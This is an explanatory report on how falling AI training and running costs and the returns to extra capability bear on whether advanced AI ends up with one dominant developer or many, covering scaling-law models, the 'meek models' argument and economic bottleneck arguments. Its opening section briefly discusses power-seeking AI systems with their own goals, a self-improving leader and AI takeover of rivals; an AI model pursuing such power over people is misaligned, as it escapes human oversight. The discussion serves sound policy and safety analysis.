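# Falling AI Costs, Returns to Intelligence and Whether Advanced AI Ends Up with Many Developers

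## What a multipolar AI landscape is, and what costs and returns have to do with it

In a multipolar AI landscape, several independent actors build and run highly capable AI and none of them can dictate to the rest, as a single actor could in a unipolar one. The actors may be companies, governments or, in more speculative writing, AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Politics will affect which outcome occurs, but much depends on two economic factors, which are how fast the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls and how much more a better model is worth than one that is good enough.

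The unipolar idea has the longer history. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine would all qualify, and a singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals. A world full of AI companies could therefore still be unipolar, if one authority above them could overrule them. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the task of estimating how likely a unipolar outcome is, once at least one power-seeking general AI exists, the "polarity problem".

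*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) describes a sliding scale from one AI in control of everything, through an oligopoly of a few AIs in rough balance, to a "fully diluted" world of almost countless AIs. Most of the interesting cases lie between the extremes. In an earlier talk, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge pointed out that being more powerful than any single rival is far short of being more powerful than all of them together. A developer can be ahead of each rival and still lose to a coalition of them. A landscape can therefore be multipolar even if it has a clear leader, or if it has only three or four developers and would count as concentrated under competition law.

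People disagree about whether one dominant power or many would be better. Bostrom argues that a good singleton could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that many independent powers may be unable to solve. He also argues that when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many powers. They imagine that each new superintelligence has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If there were only one, it would probably not share them, while a large population would almost certainly include some allies. They concede that long wars between AIs could undo this advantage.

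### Using, possessing and building a model

"AI is spreading" can mean at least three things, with very different consequences for independence. Most people and firms use a model through a paid service, sending requests through an app or an application programming interface (API) to computers that the developer controls. The developer keeps the model itself and can set the price, filter requests or end the service.

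In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic, a leading developer, to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the company then shut off both models for all customers to ensure compliance. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that the order would have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. More than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies got Mythos back first, and Fable returned to general use at the start of July. A firm in São Paulo or Seoul that had built its product on Fable had to wait or switch suppliers. The think tank Chatham House reports that a growing number of governments see this sort of reliance as a serious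 vulnerability.

Possessing a trained model means holding its weights (also called parameters), the very large set of numbers that training has adjusted. When a developer publishes the weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023, the model becomes an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, stress that such a release is irreversible and that the developer can no longer charge for the model or enforce rules on its use. They also mention that weights can be stolen. Someone who holds the weights no longer needs the developer's permission for anything that this particular model can do, but falls behind if the developer keeps the next model to itself.

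An actor that can build a comparable model from scratch escapes that dependence too, though it still needs chips, data and skilled engineers. This is the most demanding kind of spread, and cheap AI helps it less than one might expect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that costs have fallen most for running existing models, while the infrastructure for advanced training runs continues to concentrate. Its example is the Qwen3.5 family of February 2026, whose smaller models circulate in quantised form (with the weights stored at lower precision to save memory) for use on local machines. A person who runs one of these on a laptop gains real independence from the company that trained it, but the number of organisations able to train its successor has not gone up.

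### From money to capability to value

Training creates a model, and inference is running the trained model to do work. Both use compute, meaning arithmetic operations or the chips that perform them. Researchers have found that a model's performance rises predictably with the compute used to train it, but ever more slowly, and they call these regularities scaling laws. The usual form is a power law, in which the model's error, or "loss", is proportional to compute raised to a small negative exponent. With an illustrative exponent of −0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and cutting the remaining loss by another 11 per cent takes ten times as much compute again.

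CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives an older example in which raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the pass rate of AI-written computer programs from about 65 per cent to about 75 per cent. How much capability the extra money buys is a matter of costs. The rate at which that capability produces value for somebody is what economists would call the returns to capability, and it depends on the task. Suppose a job needs ten programs that must all work, and that their failures are independent. The higher pass rate raises the chance of finishing the job from about 1.3 per cent to about 5.6 per cent, more than fourfold. For a user who wants one short program and can check it by eye, the same improvement is a small convenience.

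Returns to capability are increasing if each further step in capability is worth more than the last, diminishing if it is worth less, and flat if it is worth almost nothing. Pilz and colleagues give two examples of flat returns. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so further improvement adds little, and a voice-controlled device that needs to recognise only a fixed list of commands gains nothing from a larger vocabulary. Kording and Marinescu, in a paper for Brookings, reach a similar result for whole economies, where the marginal returns to intelligence saturate because thinking needs physical work to complement it. Contests such as algorithmic trading and lawsuits are at the increasing end, because the value lies in beating an opponent and a slightly better model may capture most of it.

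Capability has no natural unit, which is an unavoidable problem for these definitions. In the CSET example, gains diminish if capability is measured by the percentage of programs passed, but there is a large gain if it is measured by the number of ten-part jobs completed. Any claim that returns are increasing or diminishing therefore applies only to a particular measure and particular buyers.

Returns to capability are also easy to confuse with economies of scale in production. A developer pays for training once and can then run as many copies of the model as its chips allow. The research group Epoch AI has worked out how output depends on T, the compute used for training, and I, the compute used to run the model. Twice as many copies do twice as much work, so output is proportional to I. Within limits, extra training also lets a model do the same work with less running compute, so multiplying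 T by 10 divides the I required by 10^c. Under these assumptions, output is proportional to I × T^c. Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. A developer that doubles its stock of chips can double both T and I, which multiplies its output by 2^(1+c), or by four if c is 1.

That calculation holds prices fixed and counts units of a given good, such as lines of code of a certain quality. It doesn't measure whether customers would pay more for better code. If a model already does a task as well as anyone needs, returns to capability on that task are flat. But a developer with 100 million customers can still recover a $100 million training bill with $1 from each, while a rival with the same bill and one million customers needs $100 from each. This cost advantage alone can leave an industry with few producers.

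### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues offer a simple model of the cost side. A developer invests i dollars. Hardware turns the dollars into compute at a rate described by a function f_h, and algorithms turn the compute into performance p through a second function, f_a:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

By performance they mean a hard measurement, such as loss on a test set. Capability, meaning what the model can do in the world, follows from performance but not always in step with it: on some tasks, three-digit addition among them, language models have improved a great deal after only a small increase in compute. Both functions improve as the years pass. Chips deliver more operations per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance out of each operation. So if f_c stands for the two combined, the same investment always buys more next year than this year:

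f_c at time t+1 (i) > f_c at time t (i)

That inequality has two consequences. The same investment achieves higher performance next year, which is called the performance effect. Reaching the same performance also takes less money, because the old investment now overshoots the target and performance increases with investment. This is called the access effect. On a graph of performance against investment, the curve moves up, which is the same as moving left. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) first drew this distinction in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, for improvements that let a model learn from less data.

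The access effect has been large. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 56 models from 29 organisations that were trained with more compute than GPT-3.

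The effect on the gap between actors is less obvious. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor at the frontier, a mid-sized company and an individual, who reach some "Capability X" at different times. The large investor gets there first, the company follows after further efficiency gains, and the individual eventually does too, by which time the other two have moved on. How far ahead they are depends on how performance rises with effective compute (raw compute multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency). Suppose performance rises with the logarithm of effective compute, a simple way to represent diminishing returns. A leader that outspends a follower a hundred to one then keeps the same lead in performance, because progress multiplies both sides' effective compute by the same factor. If costs fall fourfold a year, the follower matches the leader's performance about 3.3 years later.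 If performance has a ceiling, the leader stalls beneath it and the follower closes the gap.

Pilz and colleagues themselves drop the simplifying assumption that budgets are fixed. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, about twenty times as much as GPT-3 three years earlier. The table starts from a $100 million model and assumes that the cost of matching it falls by a factor of four each year, close to the ImageNet rate, while the leader triples its budget every year.

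| Year | Cost of matching the original model | Leader's training budget | Leader's effective compute (year 0 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | 1 |
| 1 | $25 million | $300 million | 12 |
| 2 | $6.3 million | $900 million | 144 |
| 3 | $1.6 million | $2.7 billion | 1,728 |
| 4 | $0.4 million | $8.1 billion | 20,736 |

After four years, a small firm can train a model that only the richest developers could afford at the start, for about $0.4 million. The leader, now spending $8.1 billion, can use about 20,000 times the effective compute of the original model. This assumes that the leader's budget triples every year, which is fast. If the budget instead doubles every two years, a rate Pilz and colleagues also report, the factor is about 1,000. Under the illustrative power law from earlier, even the 20,000-fold increase makes the leader's loss only about 39 per cent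 lower than the small firm's. Costs alone cannot settle whether that reduction is worth $8.1 billion.

### Spread, concentration or a runaway leader

Those who expect AI to spread rely on the figures in the left-hand column. Once a $0.4 million model does most of what customers want, they argue, the leader's extra capability earns little and many developers can stay in business. Chatham House thinks the industry may become multipolar if attention shifts from the frontier to "good enough" technology, rapid adoption and new applications, where smaller countries have a better chance of competing. Millidge argues by analogy with ecology, where no single organism has taken over the oceans because returns diminish and energy used for one ability is not available for another, so specialists find niches.

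Others look at the same table and expect a handful of developers to stay ahead indefinitely. They think buyers will keep finding uses for better models, that this revenue will fund the next budget increase, and that followers will never catch up because the leaders will keep improving. The assumption that everyone shares equally in efficiency gains also seems to overstate how much followers benefit. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4, and that several of the largest companies design their own chips.

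The remaining possibility is that one developer leaves all the others behind, which requires its lead to be self-reinforcing. If AI systems do the research that improves algorithms and chips, the developer with the best model also improves f_a and f_h fastest, and those functions are no longer shared by all developers. Millidge argues that, under self-improvement, capability must double in much less time than separates the leader from its nearest competitor. He doubts that it will, because training a successor commonly takes three to six months and a close race leaves time for few such cycles. Even a developer with a large lead in capability would have to turn it into power over its rivals before they could protect themselves, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's "lag-attack-defence" model compares those times.

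## The case that falling costs let small developers catch up

A leader that multiplies its spending every year moves further ahead of a small developer in compute, but each multiplication improves its model by less than the one before. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, MIT researchers Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that these diminishing returns outweigh the leader's growing compute advantage in the long run. They expect "meek" models, those whose developer or user has a limited budget, to approach the performance of the best models even as the compute gap keeps growing.

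### A scaling law with a floor

The measure of performance in this argument is loss. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all the tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

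No model can get the loss down to zero, because people don't write predictably. Gundlach and colleagues therefore use a scaling law with a floor:

L = A·C^(−α) + L0

C is the number of operations used in training and L0 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The values A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L0 = 1.7 come from the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, named after a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. Spending more on compute lowers only the first term, the reducible loss. With this exponent, ten times the compute cuts it by about 30 per cent.

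Both developers start with a budget of $1,000, which buys about 10^20 operations and leaves a reducible loss of 0.85. The follower keeps spending $1,000 a year on training. Each year, better chips give it 1.4 times as many operations per dollar and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much, so its effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year (1.4 × 2.8). The leader gets the same two gains and also increases its spending 3.57-fold a year. This figure comes from the compute behind the largest training runs, which grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022, divided by the 1.4-fold hardware gain. The leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year (3.92 × 3.57).

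The floor L0 is the same for both and cancels out when one loss is subtracted from the other:

gap(t) = A·(3.92^t · C0)^(−α) − A·(14^t · C0)^(−α) = 0.85 × (0.809^t − 0.664^t)

The follower gets rid of 19 per cent of its reducible loss each year and the leader 34 per cent. At first the leader pulls away, since both have plenty of loss to remove and it removes more. Later it has almost nothing left to remove, while the follower is still improving. The gap is widest when the two are improving at the same absolute rate. Writing a for ln 3.92 and b for ln 14, that happens at

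t = ln(b/a) / (α(b − a)) = 0.658 / 0.197 ≈ 3.3 years

| Year | Leader's budget | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $338 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 20 | $114 trillion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |

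When the gap is widest, the leader's model assigns the correct next token a probability about 22 per cent higher, on a geometric average, than the follower's model does. By year 20, the probability is about 1 per cent higher.

The leader's budget in the last row is roughly the yearly output of the whole world, so that row isn't a realistic forecast, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that budget. If the leader's budget stayed at $338 million from year 10, the gap in year 20 would be 0.011 instead of 0.012. Gundlach and colleagues also try a version in which the leader's growth stalls after five years, and their result changes little.

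The formula for the peak includes neither A nor the starting budget, so a developer with a fixed budget is at its greatest disadvantage about 3.3 years after that budget was the largest in the field. Gundlach and colleagues use 2017 as year 0 for a $1,000 budget. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for perhaps $25,000 to $50,000, and a developer still spending that much would be furthest behind in the early to middle 2020s. A developer that has stayed at GPT-4's reported $100 million since 2023 would be near its greatest disadvantage in 2026.

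The exponent matters much more. An earlier scaling law, which Jared Kaplan and others published in 2020, implies an exponent of 0.057, which puts the peak at 9.1 years under the formula (Gundlach and colleagues say about ten). Because the gap depends only on the product of time and the exponent, it still peaks at 24 per cent of the starting loss, but everything happens 2.7 times more slowly, and a decline that took ten years takes 27. The larger exponent is probably the better estimate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that later researchers traced the 2020 figure to problems of method, including the small size of the models.

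The follower catches up only in a restricted sense. It moves along the same curve as the leader at 52 per cent of the leader's speed, the ratio of a to b, so it reaches the leader's year-5 level in year 9.7 and the leader's year-10 level in year 19.3. Its lag in time keeps growing, but the argument is that the lag matters less because the curve rises so little later on.

### Whether anyone would notice the gap

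Gundlach and colleagues translate loss into more tangible measures in two ways. The first uses MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on subjects from international law to religion. They estimated the loss of a set of models and fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to MMLU scores. On this curve, the two developers' scores are close at first, then far apart, then close again as both level off.

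They also consider tasks that require several correct answers in a row, where the chance of success is the single-question score raised to the power of the number of answers. The leader's advantage lasts longer on such tasks, so convergence comes later for work with many steps than the single-question result suggests. The maximum gap is smaller in their graph, but mostly because no model in their data scored above 80 per cent, which caps the success rate on a five-answer task at 33 per cent.

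The other translation of the gap in loss is the amount of text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts it better, with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. This is about 2.65 divided by the gap, which gives 13 tokens when the gap peaks, 30 in year 10 and 220, or a long paragraph, in year 20. Human readers are much less sensitive, though the difference would show sooner in a passage on a specialised subject than in a random one.

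### A fixed budget for running models

Many people only want to run a good model, not train one. Gundlach and colleagues ask how good a model such a user can run on a fixed budget of one cent per million tokens. They assume, based on price data, that running costs fall ninefold each year. This is the slowest of several measured trends, and they chose it partly to avoid mistaking price competition for technical progress. Because the cost of running a model depends mainly on its number of parameters, the user can run a model with nine times as many effective parameters each year.

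In a well-proportioned training run, data grows in step with parameters, so training compute rises with the square of the model's size. A model nine times larger therefore takes 81 times the compute to train. Multiplying by the 2.8-fold gain from algorithms gives about 227-fold annual growth in the effective compute used to train the user's model, against 14-fold for the leader's. The user gains on the leader by a factor of 16 every year. Someone who started a million-fold behind would catch up in about five years, and the gap would then stay at zero, because nobody can run a better model than the best one that exists. The paper acknowledges that this calculation counts some algorithmic progress twice, but judges the overlap to be small.

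This half of the paper is more striking but less relevant to how many developers there will be, because someone still has to train the compact model that the user runs. Developers usually do this by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one.

### What the data show so far

Gundlach and colleagues checked both versions against the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests commercial models. For the running-budget version, they compared the best overall score on MMLU-Pro, a harder test based on MMLU, with the best score among models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, and found that the two converged quickly. They find this remarkable because the most expensive systems can spend far more on lengthy reasoning, which should have kept them ahead. But MMLU-Pro scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so some convergence was inevitable once the best models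 scored well.

The check on training budgets is much weaker. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so Gundlach and colleagues had to use parameter counts instead, which are available only for open models. They admit this measure is very rough, since a developer can make a small model perform better by training it for longer or by distillation. They call the result "inconclusive" and say the difference between small and large models looks constant or even growing.

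A growing gap is consistent with their argument. They estimate that models with seven billion parameters were at the frontier in about 2023, so the gap should widen until around 2027. Data from before mid-2025 therefore could not have confirmed their central prediction. The largest gap they observed in MMLU-Pro scores is also awkward for their argument, because it came in 2023–24, well before the peak that the training model forecasts. Their evidence supports the claim that access to good models is cheap, but it doesn't settle whether small developers are catching up at making them.

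### Learning from more than human text

The doubt that Gundlach and colleagues take most seriously is whether AI performance has a limit. In their model, performance converges because every developer is learning to predict the same fixed body of human writing, which requires a limited number of abilities, and larger models gain ever rarer and narrower ones. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, has no such limit built in. Training on synthetic data, meaning text that models themselves produce, may not have one either. A model could learn skills that no human text contains, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their argument holds in that case.

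Later developments have strengthened this doubt. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss, the quantity in the scaling law, does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though its models improved greatly. A follower could therefore have matched OpenAI's pretraining loss and still been years behind in capability.

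Loss has some use as a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in prediction is the key to understanding advances in AI, and Raschka is fascinated by how well loss still tracks perceived performance. But the figures Pachocki published don't look like a smooth approach to a floor. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. In the meek-models calculation, by contrast, the leader's yearly improvement always shrinks.

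The same curve has less dramatic explanations. A pseudonymous commentator, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the delayed scaling and two years of research all at once. On that view, the company had fallen behind the scaling law and was returning to it. Mowshowitz reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape is an artefact of measurement. The test text was also a small sample of OpenAI's own code, so these numbers can't be compared directly with the Chinchilla curve. They show that a leader's progress can speed up for a while, but don't settle whether there is a floor.

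Gundlach and colleagues argue that a newer technique, letting a model reason for longer when it runs, meets the same diminishing returns as training if extra running compute simply multiplies the effect of training compute, as one popular model of the trade-off assumes. They are less sure that their argument holds for contests. A tiny improvement in loss can mean that a model has learned something as important as the rules of arithmetic, and an opponent in a competitive game will look for the situations its rival handles badly. A leader might then keep pulling away, at least until play on both sides is close to perfect.

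### Who shares in the progress

Most of the follower's progress comes from the 3.92-fold yearly gain, which the original paper assumes every developer gets in full. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a group that includes all three of the original authors, calls this a simplification. A frontier developer may keep its data and methods secret, or find improvements that work only with its own combination of models and chips.

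If the follower's algorithms improve by a factor of 1.5 a year while the leader's still improve by 2.8, the gap peaks at 0.37 instead of 0.20, after 4.3 years. In year 20 it is still 0.085, about the same as in year 10 of the original calculation. Fogelson and colleagues argue that convergence survives in the long run as long as followers enjoy some steady rate of progress. That is mathematically right, but it may not help a company that needs customers in the meantime.

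A rate well below 2.8 is plausible for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds much smaller algorithmic gains at small scales of compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) credit proprietary and shared advances equally for efficiency gains below the frontier. Public knowledge still helps, however. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) found that openly available data and recipes made small training runs several times more efficient between 2019 and 2025.

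Fogelson and colleagues also warn that convergence may take a long time and that the leader may pull away for a substantial period. They use slightly different growth rates (1.36 for hardware, 2.8 for algorithms and 3.0 for the leader's spending), which by themselves would move the peak only to 3.5 years and 0.18. More importantly, they prove that some measures of performance converge and others never do, so the 2025 result holds for loss and test scores but not for every quantity that people might value.

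### A temporary window for oversight

If the argument is right, only a few developers will have the most powerful models for a limited period, which Gundlach and colleagues call a "governance window". During this time, regulators can concentrate on a handful of large organisations, and those organisations can gain experience with powerful systems and work out safety procedures before the systems become widespread. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that faster investment could also help safety, if a trustworthy organisation used its larger lead for research. But the same period lets a small group accumulate power and influence, which they call a double-edged sword.

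According to *AI* (2026), a research brief on the paper from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the window for targeted rules lasts as long as the big companies are near the peak of the gap. For a dangerous capability, though, when followers reach it seems to matter more than the size of the gap. Suppose the leader's models become able, in year 5, to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. In the original calculation, the $1,000 developer reaches that level in year 9.7, which gives regulators 4.7 years. Followers with more money would reach it sooner, and the window closes when the first of them does.

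Rules based on training compute would not cover a small developer's model that caught up mainly through better algorithms. US and EU policy has focused on models trained with more than 10^26 and 10^25 operations respectively. At the paper's rates, $1,000 would buy the equivalent of a 10^25-operation model built with year-0 algorithms after 8.4 years. Most of that gain comes from better algorithms, so the training run itself would use only about 1.7 × 10^21 operations, nearly 6,000 times fewer than the EU's threshold. Fogelson and colleagues similarly conclude that where a capability has a ceiling, export controls on chips delay a rival but do not hold it back permanently.

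Gundlach and colleagues see two options for regulators once the window has closed. Regulators could monitor a vastly larger number of systems, or try to control something other than compute, such as data, algorithms and new research breakthroughs. In the paper's own model, controlling algorithms would make it harder for small developers to catch up, because they can do so only if algorithms move freely.

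## The case that extra intelligence adds little in many kinds of work

A small developer doesn't need to match the leader's model if its customers would gain little from a better one. Returns to capability could flatten for three separate reasons. Cheap models may already do the task about as well as it can be done, something other than intelligence may hold the work back, or chance may limit what anyone can do.

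### Tasks with a ceiling

Researchers can say almost exactly how much room for improvement is left in recognizing handwritten digits. The standard test, MNIST, has 10,000 images, each labelled with the correct digit. *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2007) puts human error at about 0.2 per cent, or 20 images. By 2021, the best program was 99.84 per cent accurate, according to *Overhead MNIST* (2021), so its answers differed from the labels on 16 images.

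Some of the remaining errors come from wrong labels in the test itself. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to pick out 100 suspicious MNIST labels and showed each one to five people, who rejected 15. The reviewers agreed on a different digit for ten of those and found no clear answer for the other five. A program that read every digit correctly would therefore still be marked wrong on at least ten images, so the 2021 record could be improved by at most about six images in 10,000.

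Extra capacity can even do harm when data are messy. About 6 per cent of the test labels in the ImageNet photo collection are wrong, and Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduced the systematic mistakes more closely than smaller ones. If mislabelled images were only 6 per cent more common, ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

Harder tasks reach diminishing returns later. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates how image recognition performance responds to increasing data, compute and parameters together. Returns were diminishing in all but one of the set-ups it covers. The exception was a task with 1,000 categories and the smallest set of inputs, where returns were increasing. Returns on that task were diminishing once the inputs reached medium scale.

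Gundlach and colleagues warn that models with similar scores on a narrow test may still differ in general intelligence. That difference matters less to a customer who only wants the narrow task done. But reading digits is an unusually closed problem, and most paid work may not resemble it.

### When intelligence is not the bottleneck

In much other work, better thinking would help if another input were not in short supply. Economists call the scarce input a weak link. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) gives the idea's best-known example, the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a gasket failed. Improving the shuttle's other parts would not have prevented the explosion.

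Kording and Marinescu apply this reasoning to the whole economy in their Brookings paper of November 2025. Their "intelligence sector" contains the tasks that people can do remotely. The "physical sector" contains everything that needs a body or a machine on the spot, including some highly skilled work such as surgery and classroom teaching. Better lesson plans improve a school, for instance, but a teacher still has to deliver them to a room of children. Output Y combines the physical input P with the intelligence input I:

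Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight τ measures the importance of the physical sector, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is below zero the two are complements, meaning that neither is much use without the other. With τ = 0.5 and ρ = −1, the equation becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5/P + 0.5/I)

If a job takes half a day of physical work and half a day of thinking, a worker finishes one job a day. Doubling the worker's intelligence cuts the thinking to a quarter of a day and raises output to 1.33 jobs a day. Multiplying it by 10 raises output to 1.82. Even unlimited intelligence leaves the half-day of physical work, so output can never exceed two jobs a day. Kording and Marinescu call this "intelligence saturation".

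The limit depends heavily on the parameter values. The table holds P at 1 and compares this simple case with one that uses the paper's baseline values of τ and ρ, and with one in which the two inputs are substitutes.

| Intelligence input I | Complements, equal weights (ρ = −1) | Paper's baseline (ρ = −0.67, τ = 0.2) | Substitutes, equal weights (ρ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.69 | 1.44 |
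| 10 | 1.82 | 4.40 | 3.72 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 8.66 | 18.8 |
| Unlimited | 2 | about 11 | no limit |

With the baseline values, output rises about elevenfold before it stops, so buyers would have good reason to pay for better models for a long time. The baseline values are also not firmly measured. Kording and Marinescu chose the weight of 0.2 to illustrate a particular pattern in wages. They borrowed ρ from estimates of how well capital replaces labour in American manufacturing, because nobody has directly measured how well intelligence replaces physical input. They offer some indirect evidence from human careers, scientific research and earlier computing, but the model itself shows only that a limit exists if the inputs are complements, not that the limit is close.

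The paper also allows for diminishing returns in turning compute into intelligence. This effect is mild in the baseline, where doubling the stock of AI capital (roughly, effective compute) raises I by 92 per cent once AI does all the intelligence tasks.

### If machines can do the physical work

Robots could weaken the argument in two ways. The simpler one is that they add to the physical input, P. In the equal-weights case, doubling P doubles the limit from two jobs a day to four. The capital input to the American economy grew by 3.4 per cent a year from 1987 to 2024. If P grew at that rate, the limit would take about 21 years to double.

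Robots could also turn the inputs into substitutes, since anyone with enough computing could then replace a worker's hands as well as the worker's judgement. Replacing a physical service with a virtual one, such as a visit to the doctor with a video call, has the same effect. The last column of the table uses ρ = 0.25, a value Kording and Marinescu try in one of their simulations. Returns still diminish in that column, but each extra unit of intelligence adds at least a sixteenth of a unit of output, so output never saturates.

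Kording and Marinescu reply that robots get cheaper much more slowly than AI does. An industrial robot cost over $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, a fivefold fall in thirty years. They estimate that the price of a given AI task halves every six months, so it falls fivefold in about 14 months. If robots did take over much physical work, they would redraw the line between a "machine domain" and a "human domain" and keep the same equation, assuming that some tasks remain where replacing people doesn't pay.

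The argument depends heavily on that assumption. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), human labour survives unlimited computing power if at least one essential physical task would be infinitely expensive to automate. A task that is merely very expensive to automate protects human work only while compute is finite. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several models of weak links, including one in which growth can explode despite the bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

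### Amodei on returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has a more mixed view. Economists ask what one more worker or acre would add to production, and in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he suggests asking the same about intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and he expects shortages of other things to limit very capable AI in the same way.

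He names five limits on what extra intelligence can add. Physical processes take time, so cell cultures need days to grow however clever the biologist is. Data may be scarce, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. People impose limits through laws and habits, such as the rules for clinical trials. Finally, the laws of physics cap things like the density of transistors on a chip.

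Amodei thinks most of these limits are strongest in the short run. A clever enough researcher can design a bigger accelerator, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what once required live animals. He expects intelligence to provide ways around them over time, although some, especially physical laws, will always remain.

In biology, he thinks the returns to intelligence are high in making major discoveries, which are usually new tools or techniques. By his estimate, about one such discovery a year accounts for more than half of the field's progress. He believes that with many more talented researchers, these discoveries could come at least ten times as often. His evidence is that the same few people make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck, and that many could have been made years sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since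 the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. A better model might therefore help a great deal in finding treatments worth testing, while doing little to shorten clinical trials.

Amodei also expects diminishing returns to weaken the effect of AI that builds better AI. A response on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that he seems to imagine AI staying only a bit smarter than the best humans for five to ten years, without arguing why progress would stop there. His list of bottlenecks explains why a far more intelligent system might have limited effects on the world, but not why nobody would build one.

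### The limits set by chance

Some work has a limit that more equipment wouldn't remove, because part of the outcome is random. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call this unpredictable part "irreducible error". They think people in many fields are already close to the limit it sets.

A common way to score forecasts shows what this means. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

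p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Intelligence can reduce only the second term. For an event with a 70 per cent chance, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21, and someone who says 60 per cent has an expected score of 0.22. If most human forecasts were that close, even a superintelligence could hardly improve on them.

But p depends on the information a forecaster can use, so it can change. An election that looks like a 70 per cent bet from the polls might be a 95 per cent bet for someone who can extract more from the same data or find better data, and the unavoidable part of the score would then fall from 0.21 to about 0.05. Whether humans are near the limit is therefore an empirical question.

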